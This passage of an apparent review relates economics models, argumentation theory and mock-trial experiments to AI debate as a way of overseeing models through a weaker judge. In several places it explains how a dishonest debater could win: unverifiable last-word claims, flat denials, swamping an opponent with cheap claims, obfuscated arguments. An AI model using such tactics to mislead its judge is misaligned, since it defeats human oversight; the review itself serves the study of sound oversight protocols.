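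The lawyer wants the plaintiff to fail the test as often as possible, whether or not the plaintiff is hiding anything. But if the questions are so harsh that nearly everyone fails, the court will ignore the result. The lawyer therefore makes them only so harsh that, after a failure, the court thinks each side is equally likely to be right, in which case it rules for the defendant. In the numerical example, 85% of deceitful plaintiffs fail, but so do 44% of truthful ones.

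Because a failed test leaves the odds even, ruling for the defendant is wrong as often as ruling for the plaintiff would have been. So for a given amount of searching, cross-examination doesn't change the error rate, but only shifts errors from wrongful wins for the plaintiff to wrongful losses. It also gives both sides less reason to search, because evidence is less likely to win the case for the plaintiff, and the defendant can rely on questioning instead of looking for counter-evidence.

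After cross-examination, the plaintiff's own lawyer may question him again, which is called redirect examination. The lawyer can ask the questions that the opponent avoided, so some truthful plaintiffs who would otherwise have lost win their cases. Some deceitful plaintiffs also win this way, but Fluet and Lanzi prove that the two rounds of questioning together minimise the error rate, given the evidence the plaintiff has acquired. Their example values give the following results.

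| Procedure | Plaintiff finds evidence | Defendant finds evidence | Valid claims that lose | Invalid claims that win | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cross-examination | 86% | 50% | 27% | 19% | 23.2% |
| Cross-examination only | 79% | 31% | 45% | 8% | 26.3% |
| Cross-examination and redirect | 84% | 41% | 30% | 15% | 22.6% |

Even with redirect, the improvement over no questioning is small here, and it could disappear if the parties cut back their searches more sharply. The court in the model also understands the lawyers' motives perfectly. If a judge took every failed test at face value, the cross-examiner could use harsher questions and defeat more truthful plaintiffs.

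In a proposer-critic debate, a critic rewarded for every rejected answer is in the same position as a cross-examiner. A reply from the proposer to the critic corresponds to redirect examination.

### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why an employer may need two partisans to get both sides of a question investigated. The need arises when the employer cannot observe how hard an investigator searches and can base pay only on the final decision.

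Suppose a government may raise a tariff, lower it or leave it alone. A search for evidence in favour of raising it costs $1,000 and succeeds half the time, as does a search for evidence in favour of lowering it. If only one search succeeds, the government follows that evidence. If both succeed, the findings cancel out and the government leaves the tariff alone, as it would if nobody had searched.

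After one search, a neutral investigator has a 50% chance of getting the tariff changed. A second search might find evidence where the first found none, but it is just as likely to cancel evidence the first one found, so the chance stays at 50%. A bonus for changing the tariff therefore gives him no reason to search again, and a bonus for leaving it alone rewards him for not searching. If he is paid more for raising the tariff than for lowering it, he will search only for reasons to raise it. No payment based on the decision makes both searches worthwhile.

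The government can solve the problem by using two advocates, promising one $5,000 if the tariff rises and the other $5,000 if it falls. If both search, each has a 25% chance of winning, worth $1,250 on average, which is more than the cost of searching. An advocate may want to hide evidence that hurts his side, but the opponent has a financial incentive to find it.

*Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) points out that in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the decision-maker can commit in advance to payments that depend on the outcome. Courts mostly cannot do this, but a developer who trains debaters on a judge's verdicts does. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition* (Kim, 2014) compares advocates with a judge who gathers information herself and likewise finds that advocacy increases effort.

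The argument is weaker when searching is easy to observe. A developer can log every document that an AI investigator opens and reward it for examining both sides, so the developer doesn't need a second system just to make the investigator search. The developer may still need a second system if it can't tell a serious search from a superficial one.

### Estimates from the most favourable evidence

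Each side will present the evidence that suits it best, so more searching does not guarantee a better decision. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models an adversarial decision as an estimate based on the difference between each side's most favourable piece of evidence. Its idealised inquisitorial judge averages a whole sample. The paper finds that neither method is always better.

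To see why, suppose a judge wants to know the centre of a distribution and there are ten pieces of evidence, each a random draw from it. One party shows the highest draw, the other shows the lowest, and the judge uses the midrange, the point halfway between them, as the estimate.

If the draws are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the midrange of ten draws has a variance of 0.0038 and their mean has a variance of 0.0083. The judge would need the mean of 22 draws to do as well as with the two extremes of ten. The extremes are informative because no draw can fall below 0 or above 1, and the lowest and highest of ten usually lie close to those limits.

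With a standard normal distribution, or bell curve, the order reverses. The variance is about 0.19 for the midrange and 0.10 for the mean, so the judge learns about as much from the two extreme draws out of ten as from the average of five. A bell curve has no fixed ends, so one extreme draw can move the midrange a long way. By analogy, a judge in a debate can learn a lot from each side's best argument if there is a limit to how strong an argument for a false answer can look. Without that limit, a single unusually persuasive falsehood can decide the debate.

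Unequal searching adds a bias. If one party makes 20 draws of its own from the normal distribution and the other makes 10, the midpoint shifts by about 0.16 on average towards the party that searched more. A judge who knows how many draws each party made can correct for this, but the two pieces of evidence alone are not enough.

*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) studies a jury that mistakes selected evidence for a random sample and starts with biased beliefs. The jury still reaches the decision that full information would support, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

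Selective evidence can still give an accurate picture because true claims are often easier to support. Suppose a dispute is about a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. Each side tosses it 100 times, and one shows only its heads while the other shows only its tails. On average the jury sees 75 heads and 25 tails, which is the right proportion. If the side that wants heads has the resources to toss it 200 times, the jury sees an average of 150 heads and 25 tails and concludes that the coin lands heads 86% of the time.

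Parties can also agree on the evidence and disagree about what it means. *Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) describes a court that chooses between models built by opposing sides to explain the same evidence. The court's decisions are biased towards the side with the less likely and more extreme interpretation. This bias disappears as the evidence grows or as the court gets better at telling which model fits. A stronger judge would therefore partly correct the bias, but a developer who uses debate because the judge is weak may not have a stronger one.

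### When exaggeration is costly

Most of these models assume that the parties cannot lie. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011) lets them lie at a cost. A plaintiff and a defendant both know the true damages, x, and the judge knows only the probability distribution of damages. Testifying costs each party a fixed amount, γ. Claiming damages of x′ instead of x costs a further κ(x′ − x)², because a bigger distortion requires more fabricated documents or more expensive experts.

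The plaintiff gains from claiming slightly too much, since a small exaggeration costs almost nothing. The judge expects this and discounts the claim, so a plaintiff who told the truth would receive too little. If the judge orders only the plaintiff to testify, the plaintiff exaggerates by 1/(2κ) and the judge subtracts the same amount. The judge reaches the correct decision, but the plaintiff has wasted money on exaggerating.

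If both sides must testify, each exaggerates by only 1/(4κ), because the judge gives each claim half the weight. Suppose the true damages are $130,000, and κ = 0.05 with amounts in thousands of dollars. A plaintiff testifying alone claims $140,000. When both testify, the plaintiff claims $135,000 and the defendant $125,000, and the judge averages the two to get $130,000. The judge doesn't need to know how much either side exaggerates, as long as both do so equally.

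Two lies of half the size also cost less than one full-sized lie, since the cost rises with the square of the distortion. In this example, the total spent on distortion falls from $5,000 to $2,500. Hearing both sides is therefore cheaper overall if testifying costs each party less than $2,500.

Emons and Fluet call a procedure "inquisitorial" if the judge decides whom to hear and "adversarial" if the parties decide whether to testify. Under the adversarial procedure, at most one party testifies. If the true damages are within γ of the average, both parties stay silent and the judge awards the average. Otherwise, the party with the more favourable facts testifies. This saves the cost of testimony that would change the award little, but leaves small errors in those awards.

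The best procedure depends on how much accuracy is worth. Letting the parties choose is usually best when accuracy matters moderately. A judge who cares very little about accuracy does better to hear nobody, and one who cares a great deal does better to order testimony. If lying costs little enough and the fixed cost is low, ordering both sides to testify can be better regardless of how much accuracy is worth.

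The judge can recover the truth only because κ is greater than zero. As κ approaches zero, the exaggeration 1/(2κ) grows without limit. A language model can write a bold falsehood as easily as a modest one, so the protocol would have to penalize distortion, for example when the opponent exposes a false claim.

### Rules about who speaks and when

Glazer and Rubinstein (2000), in *Debates and Decisions*, show that the order of speaking can change how many decisions are wrong, even when nobody lies and all evidence is equally strong. In their model, a question has five aspects, each favouring side 1 or side 2, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. The correct decision is for the side favoured by at least three aspects. Both debaters know all five, but the judge has time for only two arguments in total. A debater may mention only aspects that favour his own side.

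If side 1 speaks alone and wins by presenting any two favourable aspects, the judge is wrong in the ten of 32 combinations where exactly two aspects favour side 1. A better rule accepts two arguments only if both come from aspects 1, 2 and 3 or both from aspects 4 and 5. If three or more aspects favour side 1, at least two must be in the same group, so side 1 never loses when it should win. It wins wrongly in only four combinations.

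| Format | Fewest wrong decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One side gives two arguments | 4 |
| Each side gives one argument at the same time | 5 |
| One side gives an argument and the other replies | 3 |

Adding an opponent makes the judge's decisions less accurate if both sides speak at once and more accurate if one can respond to the other. The best sequential rule is strange, though. If side 1 mentions aspect 1, side 2 can win only by replying with aspect 2. Side 2 must answer aspect 2 with 3 or 5, aspect 3 with 4, aspect 4 with 2 or 5, and aspect 5 with 1 or 4.

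Under this rule, the judge learns more from a reply than its literal content. If side 2 answers aspect 1 with aspect 3, the judge infers that aspect 2 was not available. In the equilibrium that Glazer and Rubinstein describe, side 1 is then right with 75% probability. People seem to reason in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students which other capital's improvement they would cite to counter evidence that education had got worse in Bangkok. Half chose Manila over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels, although nothing in the question suggested that a nearby city was better evidence.

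The best rule may be too complicated for a judge to apply. If the five aspects are cities and the rule can refer only to "Far East" and "non-Far East" cities, the best sequential debate leads to seven wrong decisions, while a single speaker who must present two cities from the same group still leads to only four. In this model, debate has the advantage only when the judge can follow a complicated rule for weighing replies.

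A different kind of move eliminates the judge's errors. Side 1 lists three aspects that it says are in its favour, and side 2 wins if it can prove that one of them is not. If side 1 has a majority, it can list three aspects that do favour it, and side 2 cannot disprove any of them. If it doesn't, any list of three includes at least one false claim, which side 2 can disprove. The judge checks at most one piece of evidence.

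Unlike the other formats, this one lets side 1 lie, because side 1 doesn't have to prove anything on its list. Lipman and Seppi (1995), whose work Glazer and Rubinstein review, reach a related result for debaters who can make claims and bring evidence against their opponents' claims. A small amount of provable evidence is enough for an equilibrium in which the judge believes one party unless the other refutes it. In doubly-efficient debate, too, one side makes claims and the other points to an error. In each case the opponent has to know which claim is false and be able to prove it.

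## Argumentation theory and experiments on group reasoning

Argumentation theory, a field shared by philosophers, linguists and computer scientists, starts from the purpose of a conversation, which can differ from what the speakers want. Economists instead start from what each party wants and work out what it will disclose. In 1995 the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe distinguished six types of dialogue: persuasion, inquiry, quarrel, negotiation, deliberation and information-seeking. In *Informal Logic* (2008), Walton describes each type by its starting situation, the participants' goal and the goal of the dialogue. Persuasion, inquiry and quarrel matter most for AI debate.

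| Type | Starting point | What each participant wants | Purpose of the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A conflict of opinions | To persuade the other | To resolve or clarify the issue |
| Inquiry | A need for proof | To find and verify evidence | To prove or disprove a hypothesis |
| Quarrel | A personal conflict | To hit out at the other verbally | To reveal what lies beneath the conflict |

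In a persuasion dialogue, each side has to prove its thesis from premises that the other side accepts. Walton's *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation* gives the example of Paul, who says his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga agrees that it has one but denies that this makes the car safe, citing newspaper reports of airbags that inflate without cause. Paul replies that newspapers are unreliable on technology, so Olga needs a different premise, one that he accepts.

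Walton also expects the participants to help each other by answering questions honestly, even when the opponent can use an answer against them. A persuasion dialogue that changes nobody's mind can still succeed if it clarifies what the disagreement is about.

An inquiry, such as the official investigation of an air crash, has no opposing sides. The investigators use only premises that all of them regard as established, so they won't have to withdraw a conclusion later. In a quarrel, people use any argument that hurts the opponent, fair or not. A conversation can change type partway through, as when wage negotiations turn into a quarrel.

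A zero-sum AI debate is closest to what Walton calls a forensic debate, a contest under fixed rules in which a referee or an audience decides who argued better. He ranks it above the quarrel because the referee is not a target of the personal attacks. But he warns that the speakers' basic purpose is to impress the referee, so a fallacy that impresses the referee is a good tactic. Developers who use debate to find true answers are using a forensic debate for the purpose of an inquiry.

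Forensic debates and persuasion dialogues differ in who must accept a premise before it counts. In a persuasion dialogue, the opponent must accept it, so a knowledgeable opponent keeps false premises out. In an AI debate, the decision belongs to the judge, who usually knows less than either debater. Some protocols still make use of the opponent's knowledge. In the prime-counting game, for example, the judge never examines the counts that Bob leaves unchallenged. Bob's silence is good evidence that they are correct, because he would gain by attacking a false one.

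### Rules of discussion and what enforces them

The argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst wrote ten rules for a critical discussion, a kind of persuasion dialogue in which people try to settle a difference of opinion by argument. Their approach, pragma-dialectics, treats a fallacy as a breach of these rules, and Jones, Delf and colleagues teach students to recognise fallacies this way in *Ten Rules for Ethical Arguments*. The rules assume that both speakers want to resolve their disagreement. Debaters who only want to win will follow the rules only if the judge, the opponent or the protocol penalises violations.

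Under the burden of proof rule, anyone who advances a standpoint must defend it on request. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford questioned whether every claim needs such a rule, since a speaker who ignores a challenge already risks failing to persuade. Walton answered that the rule becomes useful when there is an audience, because a speaker who can't defend a claim looks weak and may lose by default. In AI debate the judge is the audience, but the rule works only if the opponent has room to challenge claims. If a debater makes ten one-sentence claims that each take a paragraph to refute, the opponent may reach the word limit before answering most of them. Making the debaters settle one claim at a time removes the advantage of making many claims.

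The standpoint rule forbids misrepresenting an opponent's position. The encyclopedia article *Pragma dialectic* says an attack "must relate to the standpoint that has indeed been advanced". This is the easiest rule to enforce in AI debate, because the opponent can quote the original sentence from an exact transcript. It is harder to enforce when that sentence is ambiguous, because both readings fit the same words.

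The relevance rule allows a party to defend a standpoint only with arguments that bear on it. If the judge ignores irrelevant remarks, debaters have a reason to avoid them, because they use up words that could have gone toward a better point. But a debater gains by breaking the rule if a confident tone or an impressive, unrelated statistic sways the judge more than the relevant evidence does. The opponent can object, but the objection also uses up words.

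Finally, a party whose defence has failed must withdraw the standpoint, and a party whose doubts have been answered must withdraw the doubts. Nothing enforces this rule in a zero-sum debate. Conceding gives the opponent the win, while a bad reply may still fool the judge, so the judge has to decide whether a defence has failed or a doubt has been answered. In a proposer-critic debate, a developer can make conceding worthwhile by rewarding the critic for assessing the solution correctly, but the developer then needs some way of knowing whether the solution was correct.

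People who argue usually want both to win and to seem reasonable. In *Strategic Maneuvering with the Burden of Proof*, van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2001) distinguish the dialectical aim of testing claims critically from the rhetorical aim of persuading, and they call pursuing both at once "strategic maneuvering". An AI debater trained only on the judge's verdicts has a reason to follow the rules of reasonable argument only where the judge would notice and punish a breach.

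### Why unanswered attacks decide the outcome

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung showed how to work out which arguments can be accepted from the attacks between them, without considering their content. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) defines an argumentation framework as a set of arguments together with a list of which arguments attack which. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set S if arguments in S attack each of its attackers. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments acceptable with respect to S. The grounded extension, which contains the arguments a sceptical reasoner should accept, is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S.

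If there are finitely many arguments, one can find the grounded extension by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly. The first step accepts every argument that has no attackers. Each later step adds the arguments that the accepted ones defend, until nothing changes.

Here is a dispute about whether a lorry can cross a bridge:

- **a:** The lorry can cross, because it weighs 30 tonnes and the bridge can carry 40.
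- **b:** Inspectors found rust that lowers the limit to 25 tonnes.
- **c:** The inspectors examined a different bridge.
- **d:** It is the same bridge, because the council renamed it after the inspection.

Each argument attacks the one before it. In this example, c is true and d is false, but the judge cannot check whether the council renamed the bridge.

| Arguments presented | Accepted first | Grounded extension | Does a stand? |
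|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | b | {b} | No |
| a, b, c | c | {a, c} | Yes |
| a, b, c, d | d | {b, d} | No |

Dung sums up the principle with the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. When the debate stops at c, nothing attacks c, so it defeats b and a stands. Adding d defeats c, so b stands again and defeats a. The false statement d has reversed the result, although the evidence about the lorry and the rust has not changed.

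The framework does not represent whether an argument is true. In a debate, the judge has to decide beforehand whether d is a real attack on c. A judge who could look up the bridge's history would discard d, and a would stand again. A judge who can't look it up might ignore every attack that is impossible to check, but would then discard d even if it were true. Obfuscated arguments pose the same dilemma.

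The honest debater can reply to d with e, "The council never renamed the bridge." If the judge can't check this either, d and e attack each other. Every argument then has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. Dung illustrates such a standoff with Richard Nixon, who was presumably not a pacifist because he was a Republican, but presumably a pacifist because he was a Quaker. A sceptical reasoner draws no conclusion about him. A debate judge still has to give a verdict, and may decide by the burden of proof or by which debater sounds more credible. A debater can therefore benefit from a flat denial even without evidence for it.

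An argument can also face several attacks at once, and it stands only if the defender answers all of them. If there are ten attacks and the defender has a 90% chance of answering each, independently of the others, the argument survives 35% of the time. Adding a second, independent argument for the same conclusion, with the same chance of survival, raises the conclusion's chances to 58%, because the attacker must now defeat both. This is another reason debate suits conclusions with several independent supports better than those that rest on one long chain.

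In a debate with a fixed number of turns, the protocol sets who speaks last. If the last speaker can introduce new material, nobody can answer it, and a judge who followed Dung's method would accept it automatically. Experimenters can avoid this by having both sides give their final statements at the same time, or by letting the exchange continue until neither side has anything to add. In Dung's basic framework, an attack by an accepted argument always succeeds completely, but a human judge can think the story about the renamed bridge is unlikely and give it little weight.

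### The argumentative theory of reasoning

Psychology bears on whether judges can weigh arguments well. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber propose that human reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments that convince others and to evaluate the arguments others make. Listeners protect themselves against false information by being wary of speakers they don't trust. A speaker can overcome this wariness by showing that the conclusion follows from premises the listeners already accept.

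If the theory is right, people should look mostly for arguments that support their own side and be better at finding faults in other people's arguments. In the studies that Mercier and Sperber review, people who had to defend an opinion to an experimenter mostly failed to anticipate counterarguments. But nearly all mock jurors could find arguments against a verdict different from their own when experimenters presented them with one. On this account, confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes, does less harm when people argue with each other, because the other side supplies the missing evidence.

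How carefully people evaluate an argument depends on what they have at stake. In a 1979 experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, students heard arguments for a compulsory exam in the final year of college. The strong arguments included data showing that graduate schools preferred applicants who had passed one, while one weak argument was a graduate student's opinion that undergraduates should suffer too. Among students who would have to take the exam, strong arguments were much more persuasive than weak ones. Judges in AI debates usually have no personal stake in the answer, which is one reason to pay them for accuracy.

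Critics dispute the evolutionary part of the theory. Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that it may look like a "just so story", and that other theories of why reasoning evolved could also explain people's skill at arguing. The philosopher Karolina Prochownik objects that people also give reasons to build a group's identity and agree on its goals. Mercier and Sperber (2019) reply that showing allegiance can sometimes be a speaker's main goal without being what reasoning evolved for. Whichever side is right about evolution, an argument that appeals to a judge's loyalties may win without being a good one.

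The theory also departs from the common view that slow, deliberate thinking (System 2) corrects quick intuition (System 1). *Clarifications About the Argumentative Theory* points out that System 2 includes much besides reasoning, such as planning, and that reasoning has many of the traits usually associated with System 1. For Mercier and Sperber, even the most careful argument rests on intuitive judgements that one claim follows from another. Breaking a debate into small steps makes each judgement easier, but the judge's intuition about each step still has to be right.

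### Groups and the selection task

Striking evidence for the theory comes from a logic puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Many people choose E and 4, but the 4 can't break the rule whatever is on its back.

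Only about 10% of people solve the puzzle alone. In an experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 80% solved it in groups, according to Mercier and Sperber. Other summaries of the experiment give the figure as 75%.

Discussion must have done more than spread correct answers that members already had. If each member has a 10% chance of knowing the answer, 41% of five-person groups would include someone who knows it. If that person always convinced the others, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins", 41% of groups would succeed. A majority vote without discussion would be right less than 1% of the time, which is a risk for panels of judges who vote without conferring. The actual success rate was well above both figures. Mercier and Sperber explain that in many groups nobody had the right answer at the start, and members combined the correct parts of several wrong ones.

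The transcripts suggest that the other members did not simply follow whoever seemed cleverest, since most participants changed their minds only once someone had thoroughly convinced them that they were wrong. General intelligence would also have been a poor guide, because its correlation with success on the task is only 0.33. Greater effort does not seem to explain the result either, because groups usually fall short of what their members could achieve, and paying people has not improved their performance on the task. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children’s preference for small group discussion* likewise concludes from earlier studies that the strength of the argument, not the speaker's confidence, predicts whether a majority will accept a correction.

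### When a correct minority can convince a group

Truth does not win in every group. The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions in 1986 under which a correct answer is demonstrable, meaning that someone who has it can prove it to the others:

1. The members share a system of concepts, such as arithmetic, that determines which answer is correct.
2. They have enough information to reach the answer within that system.
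3. Members who did not find the answer know enough to recognise it when they see it.
4. The member who found it has the ability, time and motivation to show the others why it is right.

The selection task meets all four conditions. Someone who doubts that the 7 card matters only has to imagine a vowel on its back. *The more the merrier?* explains that when members can't recognise a correct solution, the majority may not adopt it even if someone proposes it.

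AI debate is meant for questions that don't fully meet these conditions. The judge may be unable to see the source text and have to rely on the debaters' quotations. The third condition is the hardest to meet. A debate can help by narrowing the dispute to a point the judge can settle, unless an obfuscated argument keeps the honest debater from finding that point. Questions about values often fail the first condition, since the judge and the debaters may not agree on what makes an answer correct.

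The group experiments also differ from AI debate in the speakers' goals. Members of a group working on the selection task all want the right answer, and anyone can change sides. A member who comes to understand why the 7 matters can help explain it to the rest. A debater with an assigned side never does this. After losing a point, it looks for another objection, and it may repeat an argument it can identify as wrong. The experiments show that people can recognise a good argument from someone trying to help them, but not how often they would recognise it if an equally skilled speaker were trying to prevent them.

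Assigning debaters opposite answers does have one advantage, which is that the judge is guaranteed to hear a case against each answer. When everyone in a group already agrees, discussion tends to make them more confident, because they give each other new reasons for the same view and nobody examines those reasons critically. Two copies of an AI model are likely to share many mistakes, so if they choose their own answers, they may both choose the same wrong one, and the judge would hear no case against it.

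Conflicting incentives don't always prevent people from learning from each other. When experimenters replaced discussion of the selection task with competitive auctions, participants learned as much as in ordinary groups, mainly because the auctions pooled their information and the payoffs gave them feedback. AI debaters also get feedback from their rewards in training, but those rewards depend on the judge's verdict, whether or not it is right.

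## Experiments and court data on adversarial and inquisitorial procedure

Nobody can directly count how often adversarial and inquisitorial procedures find the truth, because checking a verdict requires knowing what really happened. Damaska (1975), in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, considers this problem so serious that the accuracy of actual court systems can hardly be studied. Some researchers therefore invent cases whose right answer they know. Others give the same case to people on different sides, or similar cases to different lawyers, and measure how much the results differ.

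### Two presenters and a judge's prior bias

In 1972 John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested the claim that hearing two advocates stops a judge from making up his mind too early. College students decided whether a defendant who had answered an assault with force in a tavern fight had acted in lawful self-defence. They heard 50 short factual statements, 25 for each side. Half the students had first read about similar cases, most of which involved unlawful conduct, so they expected the defendant to be guilty.

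In the "adversarial" version, one person read the prosecution's statements and another read the defence's. In the "inquisitorial" version, one person read all 50. Students without a prior expectation reached similar verdicts in both versions. Those who expected guilt convicted more often when one person read all the statements. The gap was widest partway through, when they had heard only the incriminating statements.

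Diamond and Zeisel (1977), in their review of the book of Thibaut and Walker's collected experiments, suggest as an explanation that judges may discount what a partisan tells them but accept the same statement from someone who seems neutral.

Damaska objects that the experiment did not test whether judges find the truth. The students did not have to work out whether any statement was true, so the task was more like hearing closing arguments than weighing evidence. There was also no correct verdict, so the students who followed their bias may have been right. If the cases they had read were typical, it was reasonable to give those cases some weight.

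Damaska also points out that reducing false convictions is different from reducing total errors. Suppose 80 of 100 defendants are guilty. A judge who convicts everyone makes 20 errors, all of them false convictions. A judge who convicts 40 of the guilty and 5 of the innocent makes 45 errors, but only 5 are false convictions.

The judges were equally passive in both versions, so the experiment compared two speakers with one and did not test investigation by the judge. It is therefore a poor model of European courts but a fairly good one of AI debate, where the judge usually just reads what others have written.

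### Advocates search harder when their case is weak

A year later the same researchers studied the lawyers' role. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), 104 first-year law students investigated a similar fight, in which a man called Adams stabbed his friend Zemp with a piece of glass. The students had five chances to buy facts with points that they believed would affect their pay, and each fact cost more than the last. They then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

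Half the students were partisans, who would earn more if their client won. The other half were neutral and were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The experimenters also controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student bought favoured the student's side. When two neutral students faced each other, the choice of side was arbitrary.

| Facts favouring the student's side | Facts bought by a partisan facing a partisan | Facts bought by a neutral facing a neutral |
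|---|---|---|
| 25% | 27.5 | 19.0 |
| 50% | 19.6 | 21.6 |
| 75% | 17.0 | 23.5 |

Students in partisan roles bought significantly more facts than those in neutral roles only when the evidence was against their side. Dewatripont and Tirole's argument that advocates search harder than a neutral investigator therefore held only for weak cases. Pairs of students presented 18 to 20 different facts on average whatever their roles, so the judge did not get more information from partisans.

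The roles changed the mix of facts that reached the judge. In this table, the first number in each pair is the share of facts favouring side A.

| What the students found | Two neutrals present | A partisan for A and a neutral present | Two partisans present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50–50 | 60–40 | 50–50 |
| 25–75 | 25–75 | 33–67 | 36–64 |

The difference in how many facts each side bought almost fully explains the shift from 25–75 to 36–64. A partisan with a weak case bought 27.5 facts, about 6.9 of them favourable. The opponent bought 17, about 12.8 of them favourable. If both had presented only their favourable facts, the judge would have seen a split of 35–65. Had they bought the same number, the split would have stayed at 25–75, even with one-sided presentation.

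Lind and colleagues suggest that this extra searching may protect a side that was unlucky because the first facts its lawyers found were unrepresentative. But if those facts do represent the whole case, the extra searching leads the judge to underestimate the stronger side. The experiment cannot show which happens more often, because it ended before any judge gave a verdict and had no correct verdict for comparison.

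Diamond and Zeisel doubt that working lawyers would behave like the students, who had only one case each. An overworked public defender might neglect a weak case and spend the time on a winnable one. An AI debater rewarded for each debate separately is more like the students, since it gains nothing by saving effort for another case.

Partisans also passed on slightly more facts unfavourable to their side when they faced a partisan opponent than when they faced a neutral one. Lind and colleagues think the partisans may have been so keen to win that they misread some of these facts as favourable. Diamond and Zeisel suggest the partisans may have wanted to mention damaging facts before their opponent did, as defence lawyers do when they ask their own client about a criminal record. If Diamond and Zeisel are right, a partisan opponent can make an advocate more candid.

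### The advantage of speaking last

Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli (1972) varied which side presented its evidence first and whether each side began with its strongest or weakest points. In three of the four conditions, the side that spoke last had a significant advantage, called a recency effect. Other mock trials have found a primacy effect, in which the side that speaks first has the advantage.

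In US federal criminal trials, the prosecution makes the final closing argument, while German law gives the defendant the last word. *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) reports two experiments in which a total of 553 people judged an employee accused of stealing money from a company safe. The evidence against him included an eyewitness and the fact that few people knew the access code. In his favour, someone had seen him soon after the theft in a place that was hard to reach in that time.

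In the second experiment, some participants also said halfway through which verdict they were leaning towards. The researchers' statistical model gives these results for them:

| Order of the evidence | Leaning towards guilty halfway | Final estimate of the probability of guilt | Final guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first, exonerating last | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| Mixed | 27% | 60% | 45% |
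| Exonerating first, incriminating last | 12% | 64% | 58% |

People who had heard only one side by the halfway point corrected for their first opinion so strongly that their final verdicts went against it. Asking people for a provisional verdict did not change the order effect.

Unlike most mock trials, this one had a benchmark, because the researchers chose a version of the case in which the combined evidence made guilt more than 99.9% probable. All three groups were far below that figure, and the group that heard the incriminating evidence last came closest. If the man had been innocent, the same order would have done the most harm. Engel and colleagues recommend giving the defendant the last word because false convictions are worse than false acquittals, not because that order is more accurate.

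Debate designers can run each debate twice, once in each speaking order, and treat a verdict that changes as unreliable. They don't need to know whether the first or the last speaker has the advantage.

### A hidden fact, with and without a clue

The 1970s experiments used disputes with no right answer, so they could not measure accuracy. *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2000) used a dispute that had one. A referee decides between "Mr. Right", who should win, and "Mr. Wrong", who should lose and knows a fact that would discredit him.

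In the adversarial version, the referee is passive until the decision, and the parties control how the facts are brought out and presented. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controls the fact-finding, and the parties are only witnesses with an interest in the outcome. The experimenters also varied what Mr. Right knew:

- **Private information:** only Mr. Wrong knows anything about the discrediting fact.
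- **Correlated information:** Mr. Right has a clue about what the discrediting fact is.

With private information, the inquisitorial procedure revealed the fact more often and led to more accurate decisions. With correlated information, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures. This summary comes from *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022).

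A likely explanation is that each procedure gives a different person control of the questions, and the clue changes who can use them best. Suppose the seller of a house knows that the cellar floods. There is time to ask him about five of 20 possible topics, and only one topic would expose the flooding. A referee who picks topics at random has a 25% chance of finding the right one. A buyer with no clue might use two questions to make his own case look good, which leaves three questions and a 15% chance.

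Now suppose the buyer saw sandbags by the back door, which narrows the search to four topics. His three questions have a 75% chance of exposing the flooding. If the referee asks the questions instead, the chance stays at 25% unless the referee learns about the sandbags.

The same distinction matters in AI debate. When both debaters have read the same short story, the honest one knows which passage the other is misrepresenting, so it has more than a clue. When one system has written a long computer program and its opponent does not know where a fault might be, the situation is closer to private information. Obfuscated arguments are harder still, because even the dishonest debater may not know where the flaw is, so questioning it may reveal nothing.

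### When the fact stays hidden

Sometimes neither procedure brought out the decisive fact, and the referee had to decide without it. Shin's model predicts that adversarial procedure will then do better if one party is better informed, because the judge can hold that party's silence against it. *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000; journal version 2004) tested this on part of the same data. The referees did not reason as the model assumes, and the inquisitorial decisions were more accurate in these cases.

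Adversarial referees were also more likely to divide the disputed amount equally, as Dewatripont and Tirole's model predicts. An AI judge that must pick a winner cannot divide its verdict this way, but one that reports a probability of 50% does much the same. A judge who hears two conflicting stories may remain undecided even when one party's silence is informative.

Experiments on disclosure suggest that people are generally bad at learning from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), one player, the sender, learned a secret number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to another player or stayed silent. The sender could not lie and earned more when the other player guessed a higher number. If unravelling worked fully, silence would mean that the number was 1.

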